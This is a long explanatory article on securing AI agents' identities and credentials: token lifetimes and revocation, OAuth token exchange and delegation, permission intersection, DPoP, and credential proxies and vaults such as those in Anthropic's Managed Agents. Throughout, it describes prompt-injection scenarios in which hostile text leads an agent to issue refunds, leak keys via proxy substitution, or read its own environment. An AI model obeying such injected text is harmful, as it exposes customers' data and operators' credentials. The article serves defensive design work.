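Official advice differs on whether a one-hour token lifetime is acceptable. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised voluntary guidelines, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, on protecting tokens, including those that AI agents use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the guidelines limit access and identity tokens to one hour, which the token in the example would meet. It would not meet the IETF draft's recommendation that a token should not outlive its workload. The draft's rule is better for agents that run for seconds, but service-account tokens cannot follow it exactly because Kubernetes requires them to last at least ten minutes.

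Short token lifetimes require the platform to issue many more tokens, and agents lose access if the issuer fails for longer than a token lasts. Short lifetimes also protect only against a thief who has lost contact with the agent. The theft from METR averaged roughly $1,200 an hour, so a single one-hour token would have been worth far less than the permanent key. But the attacker could have asked the agent for a new token every hour while the machine stayed exposed.

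### Why expiry is not revocation

Staff who discover that a token has been stolen often can't cancel it before it expires. A service that checks a token with the issuer's public key never contacts the issuer, so it will keep accepting a withdrawn token until the expiry time. Signed tokens are fast and reliable for the same reason. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that the NIST guidelines acknowledge the difficulty of cancelling tokens.

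Kubernetes can tie a token to a pod, so that the token becomes invalid when the pod is deleted. A service that checks the token through the cluster's TokenReview API will then reject it, but one that checks only the signature will keep accepting it until it expires. The year-long default token is therefore less dangerous than its lifetime suggests, because it is meant for the API server, which checks whether the pod still exists.

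Federation lengthens the exposure further. A thief might wait until the last minute of a stolen one-hour Kubernetes token, then exchange it for a cloud credential that lasts another hour. The thief would then have access until almost two hours after the pod started, even if the pod had finished its work in the first 30 seconds. Deleting the pod would not cancel the cloud credential.

IDPro's *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, from an association of identity specialists, treats short lifetimes as a sensible measure for organisations that are not ready for real-time revocation or for tokens tied to one client. In an agent architecture, operators can cut off access before a token expires by blocking the identity at the tool gateway, which looks up the caller's permissions on every call. The block applies from the next call, but only to traffic that goes through the gateway.

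### When several agents share one name

Kubernetes often runs several copies of a pod, called replicas, to share the load. Replicas normally use the same service account, so they also have the same SPIFFE ID in systems that derive the ID from that account. This makes sense for a conventional web service, whose replicas run the same code and respond to a given request in the same way.

Solo.io, a networking software company, argues in *Agent Identity and Access Management* that giving all replicas of a workload the same identity makes less sense for AI agents. In its hypothetical example, one of several replicas of a trading agent starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., with valid credentials and within its permissions. The other replicas run the same code but behave differently because they have built up different context. An auditor who sees only the shared name cannot tell which replica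 made the purchases, so Solo.io proposes adding an instance number to each SPIFFE ID.

Separate names would also let operators block one replica that has read a hostile ticket without stopping the others. The August revision of the IETF draft likewise recommends that platforms invalidate each instance's credentials separately.

At least on Kubernetes, auditing is a weaker reason for a new naming scheme than Solo.io suggests. The example service-account token in the IETF draft already contains the pod's name and unique ID, as well as the shared account name. A service that receives the token could record those fields to identify the replica. That information is lost when a system such as the service mesh in Solo.io's example exchanges the token for a certificate that contains only the account name.

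Solo.io acknowledges the main problem, that nobody can write a permission rule in advance for an identity that does not exist yet, but does not solve it. One plausible solution is to attach permissions to the shared part of the name, so that a rule for `ticket-agent` covers every instance, and to use the instance number only for logs and emergency blocks. The platform would still have to issue and renew more certificates, and investigators would need records of which instance handled which task long after the pod was gone.

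An instance number also identifies a pod, which may handle more than one task. If one replica handles fifty customers' tickets in a day, its log entries all have the same name, and notes it saved from one ticket may affect how it handles the next. Agyn avoids this by using a separate identity for each user and task, but this requires starting many more pods. NIST has not settled on an answer. In its February 2026 concept paper, it asked whether agents' identities should be persistent or tied to particular tasks, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports.

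### What a verified identity leaves out

Attestation checks the software and where it runs, however finely workloads are named. In the support-ticket attack, the agent is the same process before and after it reads the hostile paragraph, with the same user ID, namespace and certificate, so it would pass workload attestation at either moment. If the model then requested a refund for the attacker, the gateway would correctly identify the caller as the support agent, and the certificate would not show that anything was wrong.

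An agent's token could also record the version of its instructions, its list of tools and the model it is configured to use. A gateway could then refuse refunds from an agent whose instructions nobody had reviewed. Systems that build and release software already use tokens in this way. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho describe tokens that record which branch, or version, of the code a job came from, so that a cloud service can admit jobs from the protected main branch and refuse the rest.

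These details would reveal an unapproved change to the agent, which is a real risk when many teams edit prompts. Prompt injection would still go undetected, because hostile text enters the context after the platform has issued the identity and does not change the approved instructions. The record of the model is weaker than the rest when the model runs on a supplier's computers, because the platform can confirm which model the agent is configured to request, but not which one produced the answer. Each change to a prompt would also create a new version that somebody must approve, which may encourage teams to write rules that accept any version.

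NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles require each agent to have an identity that is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, and call for a record of its actions that it cannot alter.

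SPIFFE and Kubernetes tokens partly meet these requirements. They can give each agent a distinct name and temporary credentials, but revocation depends on the receiving service, and neither system's standard document names the person who launched the agent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) applies two existing sets of standards to agents rather than proposing a new protocol: the IETF's work on workload identity, and OAuth 2.0, a widely used system for granting programs limited access.

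OAuth matters here because a workload identity does not show on whose behalf the agent is working. The support agent has the same certificate whichever customer filed the ticket, so the billing service cannot tell from it whose invoices the agent may open.

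## How can an agent act for a person without taking over all that person's access?

The support agent has to show the billing service whose invoices it may open. The quickest way is to give the agent the user's own login token, which it presents as if it were the user. Identity specialists call this impersonation. The service can then identify only the user. With delegation, the token names both the user and the agent, so the service can apply rules to each.

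Impersonation is already common. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) relays reports from working group members that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in to email and document systems as the firms' partners, and that insurers' AI agents have decided claims while logged in as human adjusters.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the IETF's standard for swapping one token for another, and it defines both impersonation and delegation. An issuer can limit an impersonation token to a few permissions or a few minutes, so the agent doesn't have to get all the person's access. But because the token doesn't name the agent, a service cannot enforce a rule such as "no agent may approve a payment", and operators cannot block the agent at that service without also blocking the person.

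### How token exchange works

Suppose an employee, Alice, asks a report agent to summarise a document in folder B. She has already logged in, so her request arrives with a token that names her. The exchange then has three steps:

1. The platform sends a request to the authorization server, the service that issues the company's tokens. The request contains Alice's token (the subject token) and one that identifies the agent (the actor token). It also names the service the agent wants to call and the permissions it wants there.
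2. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Alice. Her token can carry a field called `may_act`, which names a program that has permission to do so.
3. The server signs and returns a new token, usually narrower than Alice's.

The new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "aud": "documents.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
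  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" },
  "scope": "read:folder-B",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, which is the authorization server that signed the token |
| `aud` | The audience, which is the only service that should accept the token |
| `sub` | The subject, which is the person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | The actor, which is the agent making the request; the inner `sub` is its name |
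| `scope` | The permissions, here only to read folder B |
| `exp` | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 |

Several details of the request affect how safe the result is. The actor token is optional, but without one the request can produce only an impersonation token. The server should also make the requesting program prove its own identity because otherwise, as Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.

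A token for several services grants every requested permission at each of them. If the agent needs to read documents and write to a calendar, a single token for both would also let it write documents and read the calendar. Separate token exchanges, one for each service, would give it only the two permissions it needs.

The exchange does not cancel Alice's original token. If the agent performs the exchange itself, an attacker who controls the agent can ignore the narrow token and use the broad one. It is safer for a separate component to perform the exchange and give the agent only the narrow token.

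### What the user and the agent may do together

The standard leaves the authorization server to decide how much access the new token grants. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) proposes a simple rule called permission intersection, under which the agent may do only what both it and the user have permission to do.

Suppose Alice may read folders A and B, and the agent may read B and C. In the notation of sets:

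{A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

When the agent acts for Alice, it may read only folder B. It can't read A because nobody has cleared it to do so, and it can't read C because Alice has no right to read it. Without that second limit, Alice could use the agent to read C, much as the Tymshare user got the compiler to overwrite the billing file. The same rule applies to other actions. If Alice may read and edit B but the agent may only read it, the agent cannot edit B for her.

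The agent's list has to limit what it can do for users without granting it rights it can use alone. If the agent could read B and C with its own certificate, an attacker who controlled it would leave Alice out of the request and read C. Red Hat's demonstration prevents this by refusing any agent request not made on behalf of a user. That also rules out an agent that checks the accounts overnight, when no user is present. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives agents baseline rights of their own, separate from the rights that users delegate. Operators who follow it need to keep those baseline rights small, because an attacker who controls the agent can use whichever set is more useful.

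Limiting an agent to data that both it and the user may read adds little protection when the agent is a general-purpose assistant. One of Red Hat's example agents has clearance for every department, so it can read everything its user can. The agent would still be identifiable in the logs, but a successful prompt injection would expose as much data as it would if the agent impersonated the user.

Adding a third set of permissions for the current task would narrow the agent's access further. If Alice may read folders A and B, the assistant may read all three, and her request concerns only B, the result is {A, B} ∩ {A, B, C} ∩ {B} = {B}. The Coalition for Secure AI's hypothetical invoice agent works roughly this way, with a token that covers viewing invoices and proposing payments for certain cost centres. Alice or a trusted component would have to set the task's limits before the agent reads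 any outside text. If the agent set them itself, a hostile document could cause it to request more access.

The agent's access also depends on which user the token names. A token for the customer who filed the ticket would limit the support agent to that customer's invoices. But if a support employee who can open every customer's account starts the agent, the intersection could still include every account. When a ticket arrives by email, no customer has logged in, so there is no customer token to exchange.

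### How Red Hat enforces the intersection with Kagenti

Red Hat built a demonstration of this rule on Kagenti, the agent platform from its two-week trial. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) explains how it joins SPIFFE certificates, which identify the calling service, with token exchange and a policy engine, a program that answers permission questions from written rules. A request passes through the system as follows:

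1. Alice logs in through Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and receives a token that names her.
2. She chooses an agent called summarizer-tech from a menu. Her request goes to the agent service, which handles traffic for several agents.
3. A proxy beside the agent service intercepts the request and exchanges her token at Keycloak for one that names both her and summarizer-tech.
4. The agent service forwards the new token to the document service over mutual TLS, using SPIFFE certificates.
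5. The document service verifies Keycloak's signature on the token and sends both names to the policy engine, Open Policy Agent. The engine computes the intersection and allows or denies the request.

The agents contain no permission logic, so a team can narrow an agent's access by changing one rule, without redeploying the agent. A newly deployed agent cannot read any protected documents until someone writes a rule for it, whatever its name suggests.

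In one of Red Hat's examples, a user called Bob may read finance and administration documents, and an agent called summarizer-tech may read finance and engineering documents. Bob can open three of the system's five documents on his own but only two through the agent: the financial report and a summary open to everyone.

The certificate in the fourth step belongs to the shared agent service, so only the token shows which agent is acting. An attacker who took over the service could not forge Keycloak's signature, but could capture any user's delegated token passing through the service and reuse it until it expired. Kagenti can give agents their own certificates, which would reduce this risk.

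Red Hat's sample tokens also reverse the standard's fields, with the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`. The demonstration works because Red Hat wrote the services that read these tokens. A service that followed the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent.

Services that Red Hat did not write won't accept these tokens. For Amazon's storage service, Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) adds a gateway that computes the intersection and requests temporary Amazon credentials with a matching restriction, called a session policy. Amazon then allows only what both the gateway's role and the session policy permit. A third user, Carol, may read only personnel files. She and summarizer-tech have no permissions in common, so the gateway refuses the request without contacting Amazon.

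Red Hat calls Amazon a backstop against bugs in its own code, but this is only partly right because the gateway writes the session policy that Amazon enforces. If a bug made that policy too broad, only the limits of the gateway's role would still restrict access.

### Tokens that only the key's owner can use

A delegated token limits what a thief can do, but it is usually a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it. Members of the OpenID Foundation group have seen companies store tokens for their agents that last four months, which makes the tokens almost as dangerous as permanent keys.

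Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is an OAuth extension that ties a token to a private key. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it requests a token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. With each request that uses the token, the software signs a statement containing the request's address, its method (such as read or write) and the time. The receiving service checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint in the token.

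If the support agent sent such a token to the address in the hostile ticket, the attacker could not use it without the key. A captured statement would also be of little use, because it covers one address and one method and soon expires. Mutual TLS can also tie a token to a key, but DPoP still works when a request passes through intermediaries.

NIST expects DPoP to prevent many token thefts from causing harm, for people as well as agents. But an agent that can read both the token and the DPoP key can leak both, so a proxy or a security chip should hold the key, as with certificates.

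### When one agent calls another

Suppose Alice asks a coordinator agent for a report. The coordinator calls an analyst agent, and the analyst calls a retrieval agent, which reads the documents. What the document service can find out depends on how the agents pass on their access:

| Method | Whom the document service can identify | What limits the retrieval agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent forwards Alice's token | Alice | Alice's access |
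| Each agent uses its own credentials | The retrieval agent | The retrieval agent's own access |
| Each agent exchanges the token it receives | Alice and all three agents | The new token and the service's rules |

The first method drops the agents' names at the first hop and gives all three agents a token that can do everything Alice's can. The second drops Alice's name at the first hop and the coordinator's at the next. The OpenID Foundation describes a similar chain, in which the request that reaches the last service may identify only "Agent D". It also warns that if an agent can impersonate one agent with access to email and another with access to financial systems, it has the access of both.

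Token exchange can preserve the whole chain by placing one `act` field inside another. The latest agent comes first:

```json
"sub": "alice@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "retrieval-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "analyst-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator-agent" }
  }
}
```

The standard by Jones and colleagues requires a service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors only as a record. This can restore access that the intersection of permissions had removed. Suppose Alice may read folders A and B, the coordinator B and C, and the other two agents all three. A service that compares only Alice's permissions with the retrieval agent's gets {A, B}, which includes folder A even though the coordinator had no access to it. Red Hat's policy engine intersects the permissions of everyone in the chain and gets {B}, but this departs from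 the standard.

A company can get the same result within the standard by narrowing the `scope` field. The coordinator's token would cover only B, and the authorization server would refuse any later exchange for a token with a broader scope than the incoming one. The standard permits this policy but does not require it.

DPoP helps enforce token exchange at each hop. The analyst does not have the coordinator's key, so it cannot use the coordinator's token and must request its own.

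None of these methods records what Alice originally wanted. If a hostile document causes the analyst to ask for the wrong file, the token contains the same names as it would for a legitimate request. Transaction tokens, defined in another OAuth specification, address part of this problem. When a request enters the company's systems, a central service issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the user and includes a transaction number and details of the request. Internal services pass this token along with their calls. For the support agent, the details could include the customer's account number. If an agent further down the chain asked for another customer's invoices, the billing service could see that the account numbers didn't match and refuse.

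NIST describes transaction tokens as a way to help ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on. They work best when the company knows the important details at the start, but it often doesn't know them when an agent plans as it goes. There is also no agreed way to describe agents in these tokens. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that existing specifications do not represent delegated actors consistently across transaction tokens and other token types, and proposes a common format.

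### What the Coalition for Secure AI proposes

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper, which its steering committee approved on 20 March 2026, requires that permissions never exceed those of the delegating party, and they should shrink at each hop. Every tool and data system, not just the first gateway, must check the request. Gateways should issue a new, narrower token for the next service and never forward the one they received.

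The coalition also wants organisations to limit the length of agent chains. The limit helps because each additional agent may read hostile text and pass it on. Organisations could enforce it with short-lived tokens that only one service accepts, and by restricting who may exchange them.

If an organisation withdraws a delegation, everything that depends on it should stop working. Token exchange does not ensure this by itself, because the standard creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If every token lasts five minutes and each of the three agents' tokens is obtained just before the previous one expires, the retrieval agent's token could remain valid until 15 minutes after the server issued the coordinator's. An authorization server can prevent this by giving each new token the same expiry time as the one it replaces. To cut off access sooner, the coalition recommends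 a central revocation service that notifies the other components, which must stop accepting the token at once.

Its sample payment rule lets the invoice agent make a payment only if the token identifies both an agent with the invoice role and a user who works in accounts payable. The rule also checks the content of the call by limiting the amount and the supplier.

The paper calls for a separate identity for each running agent and an end to shared accounts, but it also describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share one service account. In the chain above, a crew identity would hide which of the three agents read the documents. The paper also suggests adding the agent's intent to the token. This would be weak protection if the agent described its own intent, because an attacker who controlled the agent could make it state a harmless purpose. The coalition illustrates its proposals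 with a hypothetical company and reports no tests of them.

### What NIST has asked and published

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is working on the same problem. In the center's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how organisations should handle agents that act on behalf of others, and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. They also asked how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

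The paper also asks how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from many sources. Permission intersection does not fully solve this problem. Alice might be allowed to read each of fifty documents, but a summary of all fifty could reveal something the company would not want her to know. A rule that checks one document at a time would allow every step.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. NIST has since published its August post on weak identity practices and its ten principles from October, both of which draw on those comments. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, also announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

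The main product, a practice guide with working examples and build instructions, is still to come. The concept paper limits the initial project to agents inside an organisation and leaves untrusted outside agents for possible later work. The initial project would therefore not cover a chain that starts with a customer's personal assistant and ends at a company's billing agent.

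## How can an agent use a secret it cannot read?

The billing service in the support-ticket example accepts only an API key, not a delegated token, so some component has to hold that key and send it. A vault is a better place for the key than an environment variable because it encrypts the key, records each program that fetches it and lets staff replace it in one place. If the agent logs in to the vault with its workload identity, it needs no vault password that an attacker could steal.

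A vault protects a key only until the agent fetches it. After that, the key is in the memory of a program that an attacker may control. If the agent fetches the key with a shell command, the output also enters the model's context, and the platform may save it in the conversation history and logs. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) also lists saved notes, generated code and error messages as places where copies collect. These systems are designed to keep text and retrieve it later, so staff may never find every copy.

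Many agents don't have a vault. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks still guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables.

### Three ways to keep the key from the agent

The safest option is not to store a key. Podala Narasimha's design replaces stored cloud keys with temporary credentials obtained through federation, and the provider's audit log shows which workload made each call.

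If a key is unavoidable, as with the billing service, a tool server can hold it. The agent calls a tool such as `get_invoices` with a customer number, and the tool server builds the request, adds the key and returns the invoices. Podala Narasimha's design and Agyn both work this way. The agent can do only what the tool offers, which is also a useful limit. However, somebody has to write a tool for every operation, and the tool server has to run where the agent cannot read its files. If the server runs as an ordinary program beside the agent, with the key in a configuration file, an agent with a shell can read the key.

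A credential proxy works with ordinary web requests, so the agent doesn't need special tools and can use existing command-line programs and scripts that it writes itself. However, the proxy will forward any request the agent composes unless operators restrict it.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a local broker that is something between a tool server and a proxy. The broker sends a web request only if it fits a set format, and it runs commands on remote machines itself instead of giving the agent a login key. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for testing it.

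### One request through a credential proxy

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a proxy for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit had found API keys in readable files. The proxy is a sidecar, a helper container in the same pod as the agent. In such a design, the support agent's request for a customer's invoices would take this path:

1. The agent sends the request to a local address, `localhost:8443`, without a key.
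2. The proxy checks the caller. Only containers in the same pod can reach this address, so a sidecar can take the caller to be its own agent. A proxy that serves many agents needs a certificate or token from each.
3. The proxy checks the destination against its list and refuses any other. Maiti's proxy also limits the rate of requests and the size of each one.
4. The proxy adds the billing key in an authorization header, a labelled line at the top of the request.
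5. The proxy opens a TLS connection to the billing service, checks the service's certificate and sends the request.
6. The billing service replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the agent.

The request changes as follows on the way:

```
Agent to proxy:
GET http://localhost:8443/billing/invoices/1042

Proxy to billing service:
GET https://api.billing.example/invoices/1042
Authorization: Bearer <billing key>
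```

In a small demonstration by the software company ZenML, a program that has no token sends a request through the proxy to a mock company wiki. The proxy logs that it added an authorization header, and the wiki logs a successful request with a token.

The proxy has to put the key where the service requires it. In a test by Kenney and colleagues, one proxy put a key in the authorization header, but the economic data service it was calling required the key in the web address. The request failed without leaking the key.

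### Where the encryption ends

In this example, the request is unencrypted between the agent and the proxy, but that traffic never leaves the pod. Encryption starts at the proxy and ends at the billing service. Only the proxy has to check the billing service's certificate, and the agent needs no new certificates.

Many programs, however, connect to a service only at its real address over TLS. Operators can configure them to send traffic through a proxy, but each program then opens an encrypted tunnel through the proxy to the service. The proxy can identify the destination host but cannot read the request or add a header.

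To add the key, the proxy has to decrypt the agent's request. It accepts the agent's TLS connection with its own certificate in the billing service's name, adds the key and forwards the request to the real service over a second TLS connection. The agent's programs will normally reject that certificate unless they are configured to trust the certificate authority that signed it. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment explains that operators do this by installing the authority's own certificate in the agent's container. The billing service doesn't need to trust the authority, because it receives only the second connection. No other machine should trust the authority either, because anyone who holds its private key can impersonate any website to the programs that trust it.

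Such a proxy can read everything the agent sends and receives, including customers' data. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. The `fetch` function in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, does so by default. Operators can redirect these programs' traffic at the network level but still need the certificate.

### Programs that expect a key

Some command-line programs will not start without a key, so platforms put a meaningless placeholder string in the usual environment variable. The program sends the placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) shows this on the hosted agent service in Google's Gemini API, where the agent sets its GitHub token to "dummy".

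Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains where placeholders fail. A program that checks the format of its key may reject a placeholder. Amazon's cloud services often require a program to sign each request with its secret, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. For these services, temporary credentials based on workload identity may be a better choice, although the agent could read them.

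Signing can also happen outside the sandbox. SSH, the standard system for logging in to remote machines, uses a private key to sign a challenge. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker's sandboxes for coding agents leave that key on the developer's computer. Programs in the sandbox can request a signature but cannot copy the key.

### In the same pod or on a separate host

Maiti's proxy runs in the same pod as the agent, while Docker's runs on the computer that hosts the sandbox. A company could also run one proxy on a separate machine for all its agents.

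| | Sidecar in the agent's pod | Shared proxy on a separate host |
|---|---|---|
| How it identifies the agent | Only the pod can reach its local address | Each agent presents a certificate or token |
| What separates it from the agent | A container boundary | A virtual machine or a separate computer |
| Keys at risk if an attacker takes it over | Those for one pod | Those for every agent it serves |
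| Network rules | The same for agent and proxy | The agent can be limited to the proxy |
| If it fails | One agent stops | Every agent stops |

The sidecar's main weakness is that only a container boundary separates it from the agent. Even Kata Containers puts all of a pod's containers in the same virtual machine, so an agent that broke out of its container could reach the sidecar's memory. Kubernetes network rules also apply to whole pods, so the agent can contact every service that the sidecar can, though without the key.

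An agent might be able to get the sidecar's keys without breaking out. Maiti stores them in Kubernetes Secrets, which are objects that the API server gives to any account with permission to read them. If the agent could reach the API server and its account had that permission, it could request the keys directly. Podala Narasimha therefore bars agents' accounts from reading Secrets, running commands in other pods and creating tokens for service accounts.

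A separate host is the better choice for an agent that runs code from strangers. Anthropic's guide recommends putting a proxy outside the agent's security boundary. In one of its designs, the container has no network connection, only a local socket (a connection point that appears as a file) leading to a proxy on the host. A sidecar is easier to add to an existing cluster and protects well against an agent that merely prints its own settings. Maiti's paper has little evidence on how sidecars perform in practice, because the company was still migrating to this design when he wrote it.

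### How Anthropic's Managed Agents handles keys

In April 2026 Anthropic released a public beta of Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents for other companies. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier design in which the agent loop, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote shared one container. An attacker could steal the access tokens just by using a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. With those tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

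Anthropic considered tokens with narrower permissions an obvious fix but not enough, because they assume limits on what Claude can do with restricted access, and Claude keeps getting more capable. It moved the tokens out of the sandbox instead. The agent loop now runs outside the sandbox and calls it as a tool, sending a command and getting text back. The session record is kept separate from both.

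Credentials for tool servers stay in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, the request goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the tool server, so neither the agent loop nor the sandbox holds the credential. Anthropic later added support for command-line programs' keys, using placeholders. If a customer replaces a key, running sessions use the new value on their next call without a restart, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

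The service handles tokens for code repositories differently. While setting up the sandbox, before the agent starts, it uses the token to copy the repository and, in Anthropic's words, to "wire it into the local git remote". A git remote is the saved address of the online copy. Developers often put a token inside that address, where any program that can read the repository's settings can find it. Anthropic may be describing this practice, although it promises in the same post that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox.

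*Managed Agents*, a reference file for developers who use the service, states more specifically that the token never enters the sandbox. When the agent pulls or pushes code, a git proxy run by Anthropic adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. By this account, code in the sandbox can change the repository but cannot read the token. The file comes from a third-party software package, so a cautious customer might check for the token by printing git's settings from inside a session.

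The firm Pluto Security examined the service from inside a sandbox in April 2026 and called the vault the service's strongest security property. The sandbox contained one readable credential, a four-hour token for the proxy that carries outgoing traffic. The token revealed the customer's organisation number and the list of permitted hosts, but the proxy rejected it when Pluto tried it from another container. Pluto also found that the agent could read anything the customer put in instructions, uploaded files or ordinary environment variables, so the vault protects only the secrets that customers store in it.

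### How an unreadable key can still leak

An agent that cannot read a key may still be tricked into having the proxy send the key to the wrong place. In Managed Agents, a customer can list the hosts that may receive a key, which Anthropic strongly recommends. The alternative is the "unrestricted" setting, and Anthropic's *Credentials* warns that the sandbox's network rules are then the only limit on where the key can go. By default, those rules allow almost the whole internet. If both settings were open, an agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key on the way.

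Restricting a key to a list of hosts doesn't always keep the agent from reading it. Suppose the agent has a placeholder for a key to Notion, an online workspace, and writes the placeholder into the text of a page. If the proxy substitutes keys in request bodies as well as headers, Notion will save the real key on the page, where the agent can read it. Managed Agents lets customers limit substitution to headers, but allows it in both places by default. Docker replaces its placeholders only in headers that the user has chosen or that its settings list.

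A key can also reach the agent in a reply, for example when an error message repeats the request's headers. For secrets that users define themselves, Docker's proxy searches each reply for the key, including several common encodings of it, and masks any match. It doesn't forward partial replies, because an agent might use them to collect a key in pieces. Docker acknowledges that the filter can still miss a key, for example when it is split across separate fields.

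Anthropic's substitution works only on outgoing requests. If a program uses a stored secret to obtain a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make that exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for the AI company Corvic, tested its vault for leaks in September 2026. From inside a sandbox, they searched environment variables and common file locations, sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and called two unrelated services. All 16 checks passed. The sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub, yet the key appeared in none of the places they searched. They did not test redirects, in which a permitted service sends the caller to another address, or a permitted service that an attacker controls. The results are good evidence that the vault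 prevents simple theft, but little evidence that it blocks these indirect routes.

### Stealing a key and misusing access

Even a proxy that never leaks a key leaves the agent able to use it. Pluto describes the change as a reduction from stealing tokens to misusing the permissions of existing tools. For the support agent, the difference looks like this:

| What the attacker wants to do | If the agent can read the key | If only the proxy can read it |
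|---|---|---|
| Use the key from another computer | Possible | Not possible |
| Keep using it after the company stops the agent | Possible until someone revokes the key | Not possible |
| Make requests that the proxy forbids | Possible | Not possible |
| Have the agent open another customer's invoices | Possible | Possible if the key and the proxy allow it |
| Have the agent issue a refund | Possible | Possible if the key and the proxy allow it |

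Preventing theft of the secret is still valuable because an attacker without it needs the agent for every request. The attack then works only while the model continues to comply, and staff can end it by stopping the agent and checking any notes it has saved.

If a proxy had held the model key in the METR theft, the attacker could not have copied it but might have kept asking the exposed agent to make model calls for the same three weeks.

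Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. They estimate that a vault with a proxy lowers the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the score for prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and for a key with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are Corvic's own judgements about its product, but the order is plausible because a proxy doesn't change what a key allows.

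### Limiting what the agent can do through the proxy

Narrowing a credential's permissions at the service itself is the most dependable limit, because those permissions still apply if the proxy fails. A GitHub token used only to copy a repository can be limited to reading that repository's contents. The company could ask the billing service for one key that reads invoices and another that issues refunds, and give the support agent access only to the first. The vault usually cannot narrow a credential after the service has issued it. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, by the developer hi120ki, gives the example of a token for the chat service Slack that can both read channels and send messages. Anthropic's vault cannot make that token read-only, so the customer has to request a narrower one from Slack.

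Many older services offer only one key, which gives full access. A proxy can add the limits that the service lacks by allowing only certain methods and addresses. For the support agent, it could allow `GET` requests, which read data, to addresses under `/invoices/` and refuse everything else. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a fixed policy also check which customer a request concerns and whether the user is entitled to that data. Anthropic's vault settings accept only host names, not paths, so a key for a given host works at every address there that its permissions allow.

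A list of permitted hosts also doesn't restrict which account the agent uses. An attacker could give the agent a key to the attacker's own account on a permitted service and have it upload company data there. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would presumably forward that key unchanged. Docker's proxy overwrites the authorization header for services it has built-in settings for, which should make the request use the company's account instead.

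Rate limits reduce the damage from requests that pass every other check. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers and the agent normally looks up about 20 an hour. At ten requests a second, an attacker could collect every customer's invoices in under three hours. With a limit of 60 an hour, that would take more than 69 days, and staff would have time to notice. A spending limit works similarly. A proxy that stopped METR's agent at $50 an hour would have limited the loss over three weeks to $25,200 instead of about $600,000.

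### The proxy as a target

A proxy that serves many agents puts their keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to customers' stored secrets and advised them to replace their keys. Customers had to treat all those secrets as exposed, even though Hugging Face's disclosure did not establish that the intruder had taken or used every one.

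*The evolution of agentic surfaces* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's vault uses envelope encryption, which encrypts each secret with one key and that key with another. Someone who copied only the stored data could not read the secrets, but an attacker who controlled the proxy might still obtain them, because the proxy has to decrypt them to use them.

Attackers can also misuse a proxy without breaking into it. Anyone with API access to a Managed Agents workspace can use every credential stored there. hi120ki illustrates this with two employees, Alice and Bob. Alice stores her Notion token in her vault. Bob starts a session, names Alice's vault instead of his own, and his agent reads Notion as Alice. The proxy works correctly, but it has become a confused deputy. To prevent this, hi120ki suggests letting only administrators use the workspace directly. Other employees would go through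 a separate program that checks who has logged in and selects that person's vault.

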